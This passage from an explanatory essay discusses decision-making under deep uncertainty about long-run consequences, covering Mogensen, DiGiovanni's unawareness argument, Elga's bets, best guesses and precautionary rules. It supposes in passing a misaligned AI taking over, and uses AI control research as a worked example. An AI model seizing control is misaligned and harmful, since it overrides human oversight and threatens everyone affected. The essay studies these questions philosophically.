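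Mogensen thinks a set of probabilities describes the evidence in complex cases better than a single number, and that maximality is a plausible rule for choosing with such a set. If the set is wide enough, neither charity is better at every probability in it, and the donor may choose either. He admits that maximality is flawed because it allows options like bet 5 that are never best. But switching to E-admissibility would not help, since the donor has only two options.

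He concludes that no compelling theory of choice supports the usual rankings of charities while giving long-run effects serious weight and accounting for how uncertain they are, though he doesn't claim that his argument is unanswerable. The conclusion depends on how wide the set is. In the toy example, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in *q* can reverse the ranking, so supporting a ranking would require extraordinarily good evidence about long-run effects.

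### Consequences nobody has thought of

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni extends this argument to every choice that aims at the total good. He concludes that people have no reason by this standard to prefer any option to any other, because they have not thought of some possible consequences of their actions (unawareness).

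His first premise is that preferring one act because it does more good in total requires some reason to expect its overall consequences to be better. A rule of thumb such as "prevent obvious disasters" is not enough without reason to think that following it makes the total better.

The second premise is that a person whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason. DiGiovanni's example is the outcome "misaligned AI takes over", which could mean that an AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips or that it leaves humans 1% of it. Someone might think the first is four times as likely as the second, or the reverse, and the evidence doesn't show which view is right. If the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, the expected value of a takeover is 0.2 on the first view and 0.8 on the second. DiGiovanni calculates the expected value of each act under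 every view that the evidence doesn't rule out. One act is better only if it has the higher expected value under all of them, which is the maximality rule again.

The third premise is that people's understanding of consequences over all time is this coarse. One problem is the "catch-all", the set of possibilities that nobody has thought of. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds realises that public sympathy could help a misaligned AI take over. Whether they should expect most of the undiscovered considerations to count against the campaign too depends on how people come to notice some considerations and miss others. People who like to act may notice the benefits of acting before the dangers, while cautious people may notice the dangers first.

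Dividing the future into more detailed categories doesn't remove the problem. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, and each still covers many futures, some good and some bad.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how much people know. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and her fellow philosopher William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often such work might do harm.

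### A worked example

DiGiovanni illustrates his argument with AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He considers four long-term futures, in which power belongs to rogue AI, benevolent people, malevolent people, or none of these. He gives a range for how much the research changes the chance of each future and a range for how good each would be.

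In one calculation, the research makes the rogue-AI future two percentage points less likely. The chance of a benevolent future rises by 1 point, of a malevolent one by 0.1 and of any other by 0.9. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, in that order, the effect on expected value is

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122. The table shows this pair and two others.

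| What differs between the two estimates | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A benevolent future is worth 2, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The chance of rogue AI falls by 0.5 points, or rises by 0.5 points at the expense of "other" futures | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The chance of a benevolent future rises by 0.2 points, or by 0.04 with "other" futures gaining the rest | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

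The first pair shows that even reducing the risk of rogue AI might not be good overall. In the second, the research might backfire, for example by making AI companies complacent. In the third, the research reduces the risk of rogue AI as intended, but mostly makes a different bad future more likely instead.

DiGiovanni says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air", and that nobody has reason to narrow the ranges. The example therefore shows what follows from very wide ranges, not that the evidence requires them. Someone who rejects part of a range may get a definite answer. In the first pair, the research is good if a benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, or about twice as much as the rogue-AI future. A person might reasonably be sure of that without knowing either value, as Lackey thought he could be sure of a ratio of nuclear risks. But they would still need to answer the doubts in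 the other two pairs.

DiGiovanni's objection is that the evidence doesn't determine even whether an act's total effect is good or bad, not that a probability lacks digits. In the donor's case, writing *q* as 50.000% would make saving the child look better, but the extra zeros would add no evidence.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that rational people shouldn't have sets of probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), he describes two bets on the same claim, which someone can accept or refuse one after the other. The first loses 10 if the claim is true and wins 15 if it is false. The second wins 15 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. Together they pay 5 whatever happens, so refusing both means giving up a sure gain.

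If the claim has probability *p*, the first bet is worth 15 − 25*p* and the second is worth 25*p* − 10. The first is worth taking below 60% and the second above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of those conditions, so someone with a sharp probability never refuses both. But if the person's set of probabilities runs from 10% to 80%, the first bet is worth between −5 and 12.5 and the second between −7.5 and 10. Maximality then allows the person to refuse each bet when the two are considered one at a time.

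Defenders of sets of probabilities reply that a person who knows both bets are coming should choose a plan for the pair. Taking both bets is worth 5 more than refusing both at every probability, so maximality forbids refusing both. Somebody who refuses the first bet should therefore take the second, which goes against none of their preferences.

A supporter of Elga can object that refusing the first bet doesn't change what the second one pays, so a past refusal is an odd reason to accept it. This is a real weakness of the defence, but people who keep to their plans can accept it, and if the second bet comes as a surprise, they could not have foreseen that refusing both would be a mistake. Gamma-maximin does worse, because it requires the person to refuse each bet when they consider it alone. Troffaes mentions that Seidenfeld has criticised the rule for its results in sequences of decisions.

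Elga's argument would not give the donor much guidance even if it succeeded. It shows at most that the donor needs a single value of *q*, not which one. Saving the child is worth −1 if *q* is 49.9% and +1 if *q* is 50%, and both values of *q* are sharp.

### Acting on a best guess

Many people would tell the donor to use their best guess. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) treats complex cluelessness as a sign that a person's probabilities are fragile, meaning that further thought or evidence could easily change them. A person can act on a fragile probability in the meantime, just as Howard showed that a person making a single decision should use the mean.

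Fragility also makes research more valuable. Suppose the donor's best guess for *q* is 50.1%, and further study would change it to either 45.1% or 55.1% with equal probability. Giving now is worth 3 lives on average. If the donor studied first and gave only if the estimate rose to 55.1%, the average would be 51.5 lives.

This is a good reply if the best guess reflects some real knowledge. People who defend best guesses argue that hunches about the long run only have to be slightly better than chance, and they point to forecasters who predict wars and elections fairly well without a full theory. DiGiovanni answers that those forecasters were working on much more familiar problems. Biases could also make hunches about the far future worse than chance, and nobody can check whether they do.

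Another argument for following the best guess is that, if the total good gives no reason to choose either way, the donor loses nothing by doing what seemed best before. Maximality allows this, but the donor then has no impartial reason for the choice, so any other reason, such as a promise or a duty to a relative, could properly decide it.

### Degrees of justification and further options

In several replies in 2026, critics accepted sets of probabilities but rejected DiGiovanni's use of maximality. Suppose an act's expected value could be anywhere from −1 to 1,000,000. Under maximality, the act is incomparable with doing nothing, but a small piece of evidence that raised the bottom of the range above zero would make it clearly better. The critics find that jump implausible and think the act was already better to some degree.

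One simple way to measure that degree is to divide the midpoint of the range by half its width. The result is between −1 and 1 when the range includes zero. The net gain from the $1 billion precaution ranged from −$0.9 billion to $9 billion, which gives 0.82. This fits the common view that the case for buying it was much stronger than the case against.

The measure is less helpful to the donor. Saving a child has a range of −199 to +201 and scores 0.005. If the lowest plausible *q* is 39.9% instead of 40%, the score is zero. Nobody knows the ends of such a range that precisely, so the score mostly reflects which ends somebody chose. Even for the precaution, lowering the highest plausible risk from 1% to 0.2% reduces the score from 0.82 to about 0.05.

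Critics have also suggested adding options that involve chance. Bet 5 in Troffaes's example pays 2.35 for certain. Taking bet 2 with a probability of 20% and bet 3 with a probability of 80% gives an expected gain of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than bet 5 pays. Under standard assumptions, if an option is not best at any probability, some random mixture is better than it. So even maximality can rule out many acts once mixtures are allowed, contrary to the claim that no act is ever better than another.

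This is a clever objection to the most sweeping version of DiGiovanni's conclusion. It does little to help the donor choose, because each charity is best at some probability in the set. It also gives no way to choose among the options that remain. For example, bet 1 is the best of the six if the chance of heads is 70%, but the second worst, ahead of only bet 6, if the chance is 28%.

### How coarse is too coarse?

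Other replies question the third premise. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) points out that nobody has said where understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess. DiGiovanni accepts some version of this problem but thinks that point comes somewhere before we get to judging the total good. A vague line can still mark a real difference, but the vagueness makes it hard to be sure that our understanding is too coarse for a best guess in every choice about the far future.

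*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) distinguishes hard questions from hopeless ones. Someone facing a hard question has not reached a conclusion but remains open to finding one. Philosophical cluelessness, on this account, is the much stronger claim that nobody could reasonably form any expectation, however carefully they investigated. The distinction is useful, but DiGiovanni's argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody can reasonably form one with the evidence available now. He could accept that later evidence might settle a question and still say that donors have no answer to it today.

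By DiGiovanni's standard, doing more research also has unclear total effects, since it might, for instance, speed up a dangerous technology. *The Learning Trap* (2026) replies that people should compare policies rather than single acts. In its simulation, an agent that chose freely among incomparable options gained information by acting, which reduced the number of those options from eleven to one. An agent that always kept to a default learned nothing and stayed clueless.

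This is a strong reason to experiment when we can see the results. A charity that tries several ways of distributing nets will soon know which one reaches the most children. Nobody will get comparable results about the next million years in time to use them, so the simulation has little bearing on DiGiovanni's central case.

### Avoiding catastrophe instead

A person who cannot compare totals might fall back on a precautionary rule, such as choosing the act less likely to lead to catastrophe. Kavka's principle for nuclear policy is a rule of this kind. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* shows that these rules can conflict with very modest requirements.

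Under the first precautionary rule it considers, an act is unacceptable if it is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe. If the two are equally likely to do so, the rule excludes neither. The other requirement is that, when everything else is equal, an act is better if it makes a better outcome more likely and a worse one less likely.

Suppose that one policy has a 1% chance of extinction, a 60% chance of poverty and a 39% chance of prosperity. A second policy leads to prosperity in the circumstances where the first leads to poverty, and vice versa, so it has a 39% chance of poverty and a 60% chance of prosperity. The risk of extinction is the same, so the precautionary rule allows either policy, but the other requirement allows only the second. The rule and the requirement therefore can't both be right, even if some pairs of acts can't be compared.

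To repair the rule, a defender of precaution could drop its second part and let other considerations break ties. The paper proves a separate result against this version. That proof relies on a further condition, roughly that other considerations can outweigh a small enough difference in the risk of catastrophe. A defender could reject that condition, but would then have to accept any amount of poverty to avoid the slightest increase in the risk of extinction.

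Precautionary rules also face a more basic difficulty with the far future, because applying one requires knowing which act makes catastrophe more likely. In DiGiovanni's example, it is unclear whether research on AI control raises or lowers the chance of rogue AI. If the same act makes catastrophe more likely under every probability assignment in the set, the rule can be applied, but it then leads to the contradictions.

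### People alive now

DiGiovanni still accepts that, for nearer goals, people can estimate consequences well enough that the margin of error doesn't change their choice. The Against Malaria Foundation is easy to compare with Make-A-Wish if both are judged by their effects on children alive today. GiveWell estimated that the foundation achieved something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. Even at the top of that range, a $7,500 wish would have to do as much good as saving more than two young children's lives to match the foundation.

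The same is true of many precautions against catastrophe. A government that wants to protect its present citizens needs to know whether a secure communications network would make nuclear war less likely in the next few decades, and most of the experts surveyed in 2024 thought it would. The government can decide whether to build the network without knowing whether human survival would be good for the universe in a million years.

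The better option can be unclear even over a short horizon. AI control research could make companies complacent within a few years, and a pause in AI development could help a less careful competitor just as quickly. People who care only about those alive now still have to settle these doubts, but they can look for evidence about companies and governments that exist today.

The argument is a much stronger objection to calculations that count future generations by multiplying a loss by ten million, as Kent's did for colliders. Such calculations assume that their lives would be good on the whole and that a precaution's other long-run effects are too small to matter. If either assumption is in doubt, the larger stakes make it less certain whether the precaution does more good than harm, and a break-even probability of a few in a trillion no longer shows that it is worthwhile.

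A donor who cares about both the present and the far future can't just add the two kinds of effects together, because the uncertain ones would dominate the total. The donor might set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the others. This leads to the usual conclusion about bed nets, but it needs a justification, because the donor still believes that the ignored consequences matter more.

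Governments often avoid the problem by discounting, which means giving later benefits and harms less weight. At 3% a year, a harm 500 years away gets about 1/2,600,000 of the weight of the same harm today. In his argument, Mogensen assumes that people do not discount welfare merely because it comes later, and he quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that most philosophers oppose doing so.
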